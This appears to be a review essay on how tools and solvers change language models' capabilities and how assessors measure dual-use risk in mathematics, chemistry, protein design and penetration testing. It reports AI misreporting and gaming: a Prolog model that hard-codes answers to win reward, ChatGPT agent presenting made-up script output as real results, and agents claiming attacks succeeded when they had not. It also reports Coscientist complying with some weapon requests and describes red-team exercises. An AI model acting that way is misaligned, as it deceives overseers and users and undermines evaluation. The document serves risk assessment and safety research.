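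Strong models may also ignore the tools they are given. In *ToolMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned the worked solutions to competition problems into more than 12,000 small Python tools. They gave models either the right tools for each problem or only wrong ones. GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 98.4% and 99.2% with the right tools, and between 97.8% and 99.0% with the wrong ones. Even with the right tools, GPT-5 called a tool on only 3.9% of problems, whereas Claude called one on 65.6%.

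These scores show no apparent benefit from tools, but a test that a model can nearly complete alone gives little information about what a tool would add on a harder task. On 329 harder questions, Choi and colleagues found a much larger gap between models with the right tools and models without them, especially where the solution needed many dependent steps.

### Right answers with weaker explanations

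In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) evaluated models' reasoning as well as their answers. They collected 1,679 competition mathematics problems for which GPT-5 had judged Python helpful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these problems, with and without a code interpreter.

They compared the reasoning only where the final answer was right, and they measured it in three ways:

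- GPT-5 read the solutions with and without the tool in random order, scored each for errors of logic, assumption, strategy and arithmetic, and chose the better one.
- GPT-5 listed the steps of a reference solution that were missing from the model's solution.
- A separate model, which had learned from about 800,000 labelled steps of mathematics, checked each step.

The table gives the results in per cent for final answers and for the direct comparisons.

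| Model | Right without tool | Right with tool | Preferred without tool | Preferred with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 56.0 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 52.7 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 54.6 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 | 41.4 |

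The paper's summary reports that tools raised accuracy by up to 19.3 points and that models without tools won up to 41.5% more often in comparisons of reasoning. These figures come from different models. The accuracy gain is from o4-mini. The 41.5% is from GPT-4.1-mini, which won 58.6% of the comparisons without the tool and 41.4% with it, and was slightly less accurate with the tool. The two models that gained most in accuracy also did better in the reasoning comparisons when they used the tool.

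The evidence that tools weaken reasoning is less uniform than the summary suggests, though the other measures do support that conclusion. All seven models left out more reference steps when they had the tool, but the average share omitted rose only from 46.2% to 48.8%, and some of those steps were probably missing because the model had found another valid route. The step checker's average score fell from 76.7 to 71.1. GPT-5 was both a judge and one of the models tested, which is a limitation.

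With the tool, models made fewer arithmetic mistakes, but nearly all made more errors of logic, assumption and strategy. For example, one problem was to find every set of six consecutive positive integers in which the product of two of the numbers, plus the product of another two, equals the product of the remaining two. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a script that tried all the pairings for each set up to some limit. It found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6, and wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

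The answer is right, but the search can't rule out a larger solution without one more step. If the smallest number is *n*, the sum of the two products is at least *n*(*n* + 3) + (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2), and the remaining product is at most (*n* + 4)(*n* + 5). The sum therefore exceeds the remaining product by at least (*n* − 6)(*n* + 3), which is positive for every *n* above 6, so the smallest number can't be above 6. With this step added, a search from 1 to 6 is a complete proof.

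The reasoning gap generally grew as models made more tool calls, but the calls may not have caused it, because harder problems could lead both to more calls and to weaker explanations. The researchers read 70 solutions that their measures had flagged as high-risk and found this kind of shortcut in 54.3% of them. Because the sample contained only flagged solutions, this percentage is useful for checking the measures but not for estimating how common the shortcut is overall.

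They also trained GPT-4.1 on pairs of solutions with the same results, teaching it to prefer the one that derived the answer over the one that relied on tool output in place of some steps. GPT-5 preferred the trained version's solutions to the original tool version's 58.2% of the time, and the share of missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. Accuracy rose only from 27.0% to 27.6%, and the step checker's score fell from 85.9 to 83.3. The training seems to have improved the explanations more than the ability to solve problems. Merely instructing the model to treat code as a hint had a smaller effect on the explanations and lowered accuracy to 25.1%.

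A weak explanation does little to prevent misuse, because someone who can test whether a result works doesn't need a proof. Weak explanations are a bigger problem for users who can't check the answer and for assessors who read the explanation to find out how the system works.

### Programs that only repeat the answer

A formal program should be easier to check than an explanation in English, provided it contains the reasoning. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, found that this depends on what the training rewards. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 1,750 school mathematics problems. For each problem, the model wrote several answers, and the training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The researchers compared three reward settings:

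1. The basic setting gave most credit for the right result, with smaller rewards for Prolog syntax and the requested layout.
2. The second added a reward for similarity to a reference program.
3. The third also rewarded programs that set out intermediate facts and calculations. It cut this structure reward by 80% if the program simply stated the answer, and it moved weight towards correctness as training went on.

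In one problem, Louise needs 60 cakes. She has baked half of them, then bakes half of the rest, then a third of what remains. A model trained with the basic setting worked out in English that 10 cakes were left, and then wrote this program:

```
solve(C) :- C = 10.
```

Prolog ran it and returned 10, but it would have returned a wrong number in the same way. The researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the trainers intended. They wanted the model to reason in Prolog, but the basic setting didn't require it.

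Under stricter instructions, the model wrote a much more useful program for a problem about a worker's wages. It listed his days, hours, hourly pay and the fraction he saves for his schooling as separate facts, then multiplied them. The first fact was:

```
working_days(Walter, 5).
```

A reader can check each fact against the problem and even find a mistake. Prolog treats a word that starts with a capital letter as a variable, so this line means that everyone works five days a week. This does no harm with only one worker, but with two it could mix up their wages.

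The next table shows the trade-off on 375 test problems. The model could write up to 20 programs for each problem and stopped at the first one that returned a number. "Structured" means the program had at least one intermediate fact or rule and one arithmetic constraint.

| Instructions to the model | Reward setting | Right | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason in numbered steps | Basic | 89.9% | 1.6% |
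| Reason in numbered steps | Third | 83.7% | 89.6% |
| Review the reasoning before writing code | Basic | 88.5% | 1.3% |
| Review the reasoning before writing code | Third | 87.7% | 91.5% |
| State every number as a named fact | Basic | 66.9% | 94.7% |

Mellgren and colleagues present this as a choice between accuracy and auditability, the ease with which someone can check how a system reached its answer. Their results suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small. When the model had to review its reasoning, the third setting produced structured programs in over 90% of cases and lost only three right answers out of 375. With numbered steps and a single attempt, though, accuracy fell by 21 points. These results come from one small model and simple arithmetic, so the loss could be quite different for other models or tasks. The measure of structure is also crude, because it doesn't check whether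 the facts in the program are true.

### What an assessor can inspect

An assessor can check explicit solver input more reliably than a final answer or an explanation in English, but someone still has to compare it with the original problem. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) describes systems that formalise a problem in one stage and prove the conclusion in another. GPT-5 sometimes invented assumptions during the proof, which an assessor can detect by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 instead mistranslated the premises in the first stage, and another language model acting as judge didn't detect the errors.

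A model sometimes misses information that a formalisation contains. Wang and colleagues, studying contract clauses, found cases where a model overlooked conditions in the formal version, while the solver applied them and reached the right verdict. An assessor therefore needs the solver's actual output as well as its input.

An assessor can test the program by changing a fact in the problem. If Louise needs 120 cakes instead of 60, the answer should be 20. If the program states the number of cakes as a fact, the assessor can change that number and run it again. The program above contains no such fact, which shows that the reasoning took place outside it.

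The same check matters when an assessor wants to know how much a solver contributes to a harmful task. A higher score for the combined system could come from the solver, from extra attempts or from better instructions. If the assessor finds in the logs that the model did the reasoning in text and used the solver only to repeat its answer, blocking access to the solver would do little to prevent the harm.

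## GPT-4 with chemistry tools: a red-team test of the combined system

The same chemistry software can help someone find a medicine or a poison. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous uses of the model, a practice called red teaming. One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools. OpenAI described the result in GPT-4's system card, a developer's report on a model's risks and safety tests.

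### What the tester did

The tester gave an early version of GPT-4 five main tools:

- a literature search that answers questions from scientific papers
- a molecule search that converts a compound's name into a formal notation
- a web search
- a check of whether a compound is for sale in a commercial catalogue
- a synthesis planner that suggests modified versions of a compound that chemists could feasibly make

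The task was to find an unpatented compound similar to a leukaemia drug and order it. At one point GPT-4 gave a tool a compound's common name. The tool accepted only formal notation and returned an error, so GPT-4 used the molecule search to look for the correct form. Logic-LM similarly uses error messages to repair a faulty formalisation.

The system found alternative chemicals that were for sale, but OpenAI didn't report how many. The "22" after the word "purchasable" in plain-text copies of the system card is a footnote number, not a count. According to the footnote, the tester tried to buy one of the compounds. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package still arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier knew of the tester's university post, made a mistake or had some other reason.

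Only some of these tools resemble symbolic solvers. A catalogue search gives an exact answer about what the catalogue contains, but a synthesis planner's suggestions may fail in the laboratory.

### What the test showed

GPT-4 chose between existing tools, called them in a workable order and turned the result of one into input for the next. This was useful, but OpenAI did not compare GPT-4 with a chemist or a beginner using the same tools, so the test did not measure uplift. The starting compound was a medicine, and nobody synthesised anything as part of the test. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card, gives no success rate and describes its examples as "cherry picked" to illustrate particular concerns.

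OpenAI wrote that someone could repeat the process "to find alternatives to dangerous compounds". This is plausible for the search steps, because a catalogue search works the same way for any molecule. It is less certain for the other steps, because the test didn't cover whether the released version of GPT-4 would refuse such a request or whether a supplier would look more closely at an order for something dangerous.

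Without tools, GPT-4's answers about weapons were often too vague to use, impractical or wrong, and longer answers were more likely to contain errors. Testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances, but it readily re-engineered some known ones, including harmful ones. It also saved time compared with a search engine, in some cases several hours.

Chemistry tools can correct some of these faults. A database can supply the right structure when the model misremembers one, and a catalogue can replace a guess about what is for sale. The tools can't provide laboratory equipment or controlled materials, which OpenAI lists as separate obstacles. A test of GPT-4 alone would still have missed some of what the combined system could do, though one example isn't enough to measure how much. OpenAI concluded that developers should test powerful systems "in context", including the tools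 and organisations around them.

Lauren Kahn, who studies how AI could affect the risk of accidental conflict, spent about ten hours testing GPT-4 for OpenAI. In *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do …* (Gaulkin, 2023), she said she "didn't think it was that scary", but that the question would matter more if the model were "hooked up to other systems". She had no measurements of a connected system to support this judgement.

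### Coscientist and ChemCrow

Two chemistry agents, systems in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions, appeared as preprints in April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release. One was ChemCrow. The Financial Times (2023) listed Andrew White, one of ChemCrow's creators, among GPT-4's red teamers, but OpenAI did not name the person who ran the chemistry test.

The other agent, Coscientist, used GPT-4 to search the web, run Python, read equipment manuals and control laboratory robots. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) had it plan and run two well-known types of reaction. Its first robot program used the wrong name for a command, which it corrected after checking the manual. Both reactions produced the intended product, although people had to move the plates by hand.

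Boiko and colleagues also compared models with and without web search by asking each system how to make seven common compounds. They graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 as a pass. GPT-4 with search scored 5 in every trial on four compounds and was the only system to pass on a fifth. Some models without search did better on the other two, possibly because instructions for making them are widespread.

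In another experiment, GPT-4 did the job of a solver itself. It had 20 attempts to find the conditions that gave the highest yield from a reaction, using a table of known results. The researchers scored each attempt as

normalised advantage = (yield − average yield) / (highest yield − average yield),

so random choices score about 0 and the best possible choice scores 1. GPT-4 did better than a standard optimisation program. Boiko and colleagues could not rule out that it had seen the data in training, but they thought its first guesses would then have been better.

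In their much smaller dual-use test, reported in the preprint *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023), they gave Coscientist 11 prompts about illegal drugs and chemical weapons. In four cases (36%), it proposed a synthesis and began looking up how to carry it out. The test shows how often the system complied with a harmful request, but not whether its plans would have worked or whether GPT-4 would have complied less often without the tools. The researchers withheld the full code and prompts for safety reasons, but acknowledged that others could reproduce the results with existing software.

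In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison. They built ChemCrow by connecting GPT-4 to 18 tools, and tested it on 14 tasks with GPT-4 alone as the control. Four expert chemists graded the answers. According to *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, ChemCrow scored 9.24 out of 10 for accuracy and GPT-4 alone scored 4.79. GPT-4 alone did better on some easy tasks that it could answer from memory, and the experts rated the two systems' reasoning about equally.

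A separate copy of GPT-4 also graded the answers, and it rated those from GPT-4 without tools higher. Bran and colleagues attributed this to the fluent, complete style of those answers, which hid factual errors. An automatic grader in a misuse test could make the same mistake and fail to detect most of the capability that the tools add.

ChemCrow also planned and ran the synthesis of an insect repellent and three known catalysts on a robotic platform. Bran and colleagues say that someone with access to the same tools could use them one by one "with likely the same result". They therefore consider ChemCrow's risks similar to those of the separate tools and see no current need for extensive safeguards. But they also write that ChemCrow lowers the barrier for non-experts, and that many experimental chemists lack the computing skills to combine such tools. If both points are right, the combined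 system adds little for experts but may help others considerably. The comparison with GPT-4 alone doesn't test this, because it doesn't include people using the tools without a model.

As a safeguard, ChemCrow checks a compound against lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and against a database of explosives, before it plans a synthesis. In the preprint, *ChemCrow* (2023), a request for a molecule similar to a known explosive triggered the check, and the system stopped. This demonstration is useful but covers only one case. The check also applies only to people who use ChemCrow's own software, and someone who built a similar system could leave it out.

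A later agent with a larger set of tools gave more mixed results. *ChemToolAgent* (2024) reports large gains on specialised chemistry tasks but no advantage over the underlying models on general chemistry questions. Most errors came from the tools on the specialised tasks and from the model's reasoning on the general questions.

### Agents that run protein design software

The most direct recent evidence on biological design tools comes from *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026). The team, from the American biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested whether models could use specialised software to redesign a protein from a virus that infects humans. They kept the virus and the intended change secret, and nobody made the proteins.

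The design programs are AI models, not symbolic solvers. One proposes protein sequences and another predicts their shape, so their output can be wrong even when the input is right. The language model still does much the same job as with a solver.

Cai and colleagues divided the work into a planning task and eight practical steps, and ran each of 15 models ten times on each. Every step came with the correct answers from earlier steps where the model needed them. Eleven human experts, who could not use AI assistants, did the planning task and two of the practical steps. These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

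| | Planning | Running the design program | Choosing the best designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Experts with the preferred experience | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without runs that stopped early | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

The experts had only an hour to write a plan, which may explain part of their low score. Their experience mattered most in running the program, where those with only the minimum qualifications averaged 0.72. A model that can run the program could therefore help people who know biology but don't know how to use it.

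Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on all eight practical steps. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the success rates to estimate how often a model would complete the whole sequence. Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score in every run on four of the steps, so only its rates on the other four reduce the result:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027,

or about one attempt in 37. The two lowest rates are for steps that need biological judgement and involve no design software. The estimate assumes that the steps are independent, and it requires a perfect score each time, although a less than perfect design might still work. A person also couldn't simply repeat the process until it succeeded, because recognising a working protein takes laboratory tests.

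DeepSeek's two rows show how much its performance depends on the scaffold. Its scores imply that it kept going in only about three of the ten runs with the design program, but in those it did as well as the best experts. A scaffold that restarted stalled runs might recover much of the difference. This matters for misuse because DeepSeek V3.2 is open-weight, so people can download it and run it with their own scaffold.

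Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused every task, so their results are evidence about their safeguards but not their ability. All 15 models are now behind the leading ones, so the scores probably underestimate what current models could do if they didn't refuse. Cai and colleagues conclude that models can lower the barriers to protein design. The scores reasonably support this, but they did not test people with and without a model, which they name as the next step.

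### People with and without models

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, did make that comparison, but for general access to language models, not design software. They gave 57 people with little biology experience a range of difficult tasks on a computer, with either access to several leading models from 2025 or only the internet. Ten participants alternated between the two conditions, and the other 47, who could program, each worked in one.

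The headline result, that people with models were "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio. If *p* is the chance of a right answer, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and these rose by a factor of 4.16. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. This is still a large gain, but the people with models got most answers wrong.

The gain also varied by task and was largest when participants had to write code to design DNA fragments, where the average score was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. CodeSteer's largest gains also came on tasks with explicit rules. On a long virology task, people with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that task, so models had less to add. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions,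 and some models refused to help.

Models working alone often did better than people using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.492, while people using models scored 0.253. Uplift therefore depends on how well people use a system as well as on what it can do. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. This figure is worrying, but it doesn't measure how often harmful requests succeeded.

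### How OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and use a person's connected applications. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as "High" for biological risk. OpenAI uses this level for a system that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and was taking a precaution, although Fortune presented the classification as meaning that it could.

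OpenAI's stated reason was that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and the new one was a further small improvement, not that the new one had access to tools. But some of the evidence for that improvement came from tasks where tools helped. SecureBio's testers found that the agent did roughly as well as the earlier model o3 on tasks that gained little from consulting many sources, and better on tasks that gained a lot. On ten biology questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The testers had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so this difference may be somewhat exaggerated.

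An accident during testing also suggests that the agent's use of tools raised its scores. Partway through, the agent apparently stopped carrying out long chains of searches and code and began answering after one short step. On the questions that SecureBio tested at that point, it scored below o3. This resembles an ablation, but nobody controlled what had changed, and it covered few questions. The comparison with o3 has a similar weakness, because the model and its tools both differed. Separating their effects would require testing the same model with and without each tool.

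The agent did badly with biological design software. When SecureBio asked it to use one such program, the agent could not install or run the software. It wrote substitute scripts instead and presented their output as the program's real results. In ABLE the software was already installed, so the better results there don't show that newer models could have set it up themselves. Seven other experts who tried the agent also found it weaker at carrying out tasks than at answering questions. They thought it could save days of research, but that its wrong details could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

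OpenAI did not separately estimate the risk from tools, but one of its safeguards, an automated monitor, checked the agent's calls to external tools as well as users' messages and final answers. OpenAI treated the agent as High for biology and chemistry, and soon did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model. In August 2026 it extended this classification to new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, including the default model for free users.

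## CheckMate: a symbolic planner added to a penetration-testing agent

Most of the chemistry and protein tools only resembled symbolic solvers, but CheckMate, a computer security system from December 2025, connects a language model to a real one, a symbolic planner (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*). The combined system broke into test systems more often than a strong coding agent working alone, at about half the cost. This is good evidence that the combined system performs better than the coding agent, but much weaker evidence that the planner is the reason.

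A penetration test is an attack that a computer system's owner authorises to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. Skilled testers are scarce and expensive, and they often have little time, so there is a clear case for automating their work. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a full test at 2,500 to 50,000 dollars and reports that about 71% of projects have to fit into a single week.

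The work is also dual-use. The owner's permission separates a penetration test from a crime, but the technical steps can be the same, so it is hard to design safeguards that block misuse without also blocking legitimate work. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and limited its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might misclassify legitimate work as misuse.

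### How a classical planner works

A classical planner needs a list of facts describing the current state, a list of possible actions, and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true beforehand, and effects, which are facts that the action makes true or false.

Suppose that someone in a hall wants to open a locked door, and the key is in the kitchen. The planner might have these actions:

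| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | in the hall | in the kitchen | in the hall |
| Take the key | in the kitchen, key in the kitchen | holding the key | key in the kitchen |
| Return to the hall | in the kitchen | in the hall | in the kitchen |
| Unlock the door | in the hall, holding the key, door locked | door unlocked | door locked |
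| Open the door | in the hall, door unlocked | door open | door closed |

If *S* is the current set of facts, an action produces the new set

S′ = (S − D) ∪ A,

where *A* contains the facts that become true and *D* the facts that become false. At the start, going to the kitchen is the only action whose preconditions hold. The planner can search forward from there, or backward from the goal: an open door requires an unlocked door, which requires the key, which requires a trip to the kitchen. Either way it arrives at the five actions in the order of the table.

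Finding a valid sequence is trivial with five actions, but not with thousands. A language model planning in text may skip a step, repeat one or forget what it has already found. A classical planner keeps an exact record and, given enough time, will find a valid sequence if one exists. As with other solvers, this guarantee applies only to the problem as described, so the plan fails if somebody has moved the key since the description was written.

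Classical planning also assumes that the description is complete and that every action has a predictable result. Neither is true of penetration testing, where the tester starts with few facts and spends much of the time finding more. Some earlier researchers modelled the uncertainty with probabilities, but Wang and colleagues point out that those models become too large to compute and that the probabilities are hard to obtain.

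### Who does what in CheckMate

CheckMate deals with this problem by leaving some effects blank until the action has happened. In the household example, "look in the drawer" would have an unknown effect. Once the person has looked, the model would add the fact that the key is there, or that it isn't. The system works in a loop:

1. The planner checks whether the known facts already allow a complete route to the goal. If they do, the system follows it.
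2. If not, the planner goes through a library of predefined actions. For each action that some chain of steps could reach, it puts the first step of the chain on a list.
3. The language model chooses one action from the list.
4. An agent running on the model carries out the action. The library supplies most of the command, and the planner fills in details such as the target's address.
5. The system turns the result into facts for the planner. Fixed rules handle output in a regular format, and the model handles the rest.

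The loop ends when the system reaches the goal or runs out of actions. If it runs out, the published algorithm reports the task as "unsolvable", though this only means that no actions in the library are left to try.

Wang and colleagues describe the planner as an external "brain", which slightly overstates its role. The planner works out which actions are possible and keeps the record, but the model usually chooses what to do next.

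The last step is a form of formalisation, so a mistake by the model can enter the planner's state there. Such mistakes are common in other systems. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, checked 360 runs of three penetration-testing systems by hand. The systems reported success in 132 runs, but only 69 of those reports were valid. In one failed run, the system received an error response and carried on as if its attack had worked. In CheckMate, the same mistake would add a false fact to the state. The published algorithm never removes facts, so the planner would continue to rely on the false one.

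### The test on 120 targets

The targets came from Vulhub, a public collection of software with known weaknesses. Wang and colleagues picked 120 at random and disguised them so that a model couldn't recognise the exercise by name. A model could still remember the weaknesses from its training, since they are all public.

The researchers used eleven milestones to measure how far each attempt got. The first is identifying the services a machine offers, the third is confirming a specific weakness, and the seventh is opening an interactive session with an ordinary user's rights. Later ones include gaining an administrator's rights, moving to other machines and obtaining passwords or private data. The researchers compared each attempt with the known solution by hand, so false claims of success should not have inflated the results.

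CheckMate reached the seventh milestone in 88% of attempts, whereas earlier specialised systems rarely got past the fourth. The only serious competitor was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code was given only a description of the task and a standard set of security tools.

According to the paper, CheckMate improved success rates over Claude Code "by over 20%", but it is unclear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. If the figure refers to the seventh milestone, Claude Code's rate was below 68% if it means percentage points, or below about 73% (88 ÷ 1.2) if it means a relative increase. Either way, the gap is at least about 15 points, which is unlikely to be chance with 120 targets.

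Wang and colleagues then compared cost and time on 20 tasks that both systems could solve, and ran tasks three times each to measure consistency. They give CheckMate's average cost and time and the percentage saved (53% and 54%), from which the figures for Claude Code follow:

| | CheckMate | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $0.68 | about $1.45 |
| Average time | 7.75 minutes | about 17 minutes |
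| Tasks solved in all three runs | 100% | 75% |
| Variation in cost between runs | 0.129 | 0.451 |
| Variation in time between runs | 0.093 | 0.325 |

The last two rows show the standard deviation divided by the mean. By this measure, CheckMate's cost and time varied less than a third as much as Claude Code's.

The averages exclude tasks that either system couldn't solve, and with them long, expensive failures, so they don't show what an attempt on a new target would cost. The 100% probably comes from the same 20 tasks. It can't apply to all 120 targets, because 12% of CheckMate's attempts on them fell short of the seventh milestone. A system that succeeds nine times out of ten will succeed three times in a row only about 73% of the time (0.9³), so Claude Code may have been quite reliable on any single run.

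The test's biggest limitation is its targets. Each one imitates a weakness in a single application, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many may offer no way to reach the last four milestones. Real attacks on organisations often pass through several machines. The test left out these longer chains of actions, where a planner should help most.

### The planner or the library?

CheckMate gave the model a planner and a library of ready-made actions, both of which Claude Code lacked. The library alone could explain a good deal of CheckMate's advantage. It contains specialised tools that Claude Code tended to neglect in favour of writing its own scripts, and the model no longer has to compose long commands, a common source of errors.

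One case described in detail suggests that the library of stored actions, more than the planner, explains CheckMate's advantage. CheckMate broke into the target in three steps, which required little planning, while Claude Code took 26. Claude Code wandered between approaches, which a planner would help to prevent. But it also failed to connect the software version it had found with the most suitable known weakness, whereas CheckMate had a stored action for exactly that version.

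The paper's ablation study doesn't settle the question. It compares CheckMate with plain Claude Code and two modified versions of Claude Code on 20 tasks. One version could search a database describing more than 14,000 specialised tools, and the other kept a structured plan in a file and updated it after every command. Both changes made Claude Code more efficient, but CheckMate was still the cheapest and fastest.

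The database version gave the model the knowledge without the planner, but as text it had to look up and interpret rather than as ready-made actions. The study lacks a comparison with a model that chooses freely from CheckMate's own library with the planner switched off. It also does not show why the success rate was higher, because all four systems succeeded at least once and the comparison covered cost, time and consistency.

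*Incalmo* (2025) describes a system from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic that reverses CheckMate's division of work. The language model plans the high-level tasks, and other software carries them out. In June 2025 Anthropic reported tests of six models on ten simulated networks, most of them with 25 to 50 machines. Without Incalmo, no model completed an attack on any network. With it, models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four.

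So these models could plan well enough once other software handled the details, which again suggests that ready-made actions matter a great deal. The test doesn't isolate their effect, though, because Incalmo also tracks which paths are open, which is part of what a planner does, and its developers built some of the tools with these particular networks in mind. The networks had no active defences.

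The planner may help mainly by getting the model to use the library. Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six penetration-testing systems, and four scored higher. In several systems the model had to look up the knowledge itself. It seldom did, and the results often misled it when it did. The best system in the study ran its stored checks automatically on every page it found, and it scored slightly worse without them. CheckMate's model doesn't have to search the library either, because the planner presents an action only when the known facts make it relevant. If this is how the gain arises, it will be hard to separate the planner's contribution from the library's.

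The baseline's performance also depended on pairing Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code. Wang and colleagues tried replacing Claude Code with another agent program and, separately, replacing Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's o4-mini. Neither version confirmed a specific weakness on any target, and both sometimes stopped to wait for a person's instructions, much as DeepSeek's model stalled in the protein design tests. A tester who had tried Sonnet 4.5 only with the other agent program would have badly underestimated it.

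### Do newer models still need a planner?

Peng and colleagues published the broadest comparison of such systems in April 2026. They describe CheckMate but did not test it, and they tested only systems with public code. They ran 13 specialised systems and two plain coding agents twice on 22 web security challenges, using DeepSeek V3.2 throughout. Harder challenges earned more points, and the maximum total was 130. The specialised systems scored between 18 and 88. The plain agents, which had short instructions and general tools, scored 72 and 69 and beat nine of the 13 specialised systems.

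Extra structure can evidently lower performance as well as raise it. One specialised system built on Claude Code required the model to write a Python script for every test, whereas plain Claude Code could send a request directly and read the reply. The specialised system scored 68, one point below plain Claude Code.

Peng and colleagues also tried stronger models in two of the systems. With Claude Opus 4.6, the gap narrowed from 11 points to 7, but a single success on a hard challenge is worth 5 points, so the change means little. With GPT-5.2 the gap widened to 19, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the system that had been behind scored higher. The results show that the scaffold's effect depends on the model, but not that better models make the scaffold irrelevant.

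In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that many older scaffolds only made up for temporary weaknesses, such as a model's short memory. Five such systems solved between 27% and 39% of 104 web challenges with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The best system's lead over the worst fell from 12 percentage points to 9. This modest drop looks larger in the paper, which reports the lead as a share of the worst score (44%, then 22.5%).

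The same team built a new system, PentestGPT v2, and ran the kind of ablation that CheckMate lacks. They started with GPT-5.2 and basic access to a computer, then added one part at a time:

| Parts of the system | Web challenges solved | Separate machines fully compromised (of 13) | Networked machines compromised (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with basic access | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Tools added | 68% | 9 | 2 |
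| Planning added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Memory added | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Tools helped most on the web challenges, which usually take one to three steps, and made no difference on the network, where an attack has to link five to ten steps. Planning helped on all three tests, but on the network it added only one machine out of five, so the nine-point gain on the web challenges is firmer evidence. Letting the model reason for longer raised scores on the web challenges by 6 to 10 points, but the older systems remained far behind.

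CheckMate is the best evidence that a fairly recent model still gains from an external planner. Its planner, which is not a classical one, keeps a tree of possible approaches and estimates how promising each is, partly from the model's judgement of how many steps remain. It is not guaranteed to find a route that exists. On one machine, it gave up on an undocumented system after three failed attempts because it couldn't distinguish a difficult problem from a hopeless one.

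Better models can now do some tasks that previously required a scaffold. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the simulated networks without the Incalmo toolkit. One was a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, which an older model had managed only with the toolkit. Anthropic's detailed results show that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only two of five trials on that network, and made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks tested.

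Yu and colleagues also got mixed results when they replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.1. The share of the 20 tasks solved at least once in three tries rose from 15% to 35% for one system and from 25% to 50% for another, but stayed at 45% for the third.

Researchers still disagree about whether the language model or a classical planner should do the planning. *ZERO-APT* (2026) dismisses systems in which a model assists a classical planner as "automation, not autonomy", and argues that stronger models have so far produced stronger agents. *MazeRunner* (2026) calls classical planners logically consistent but brittle against real targets, but also finds critical deficiencies in planning by language models. *CVE2AP* (2026) combines the two, using language models to write attack paths in the standard input language of classical planners. None of these studies reports a test of CheckMate's approach with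 the leading models of late 2026, so its advantage over Sonnet 4.5 may not carry over to them.

### Ethics and release

Wang and colleagues write that they used only publicly accessible techniques, developed no new attacks on unknown weaknesses, and ran every experiment in authorised virtual environments. They intend to tell the companies whose products they used about the potential for offensive use, and they say they don't endorse misuse. They don't mention releasing CheckMate's code.

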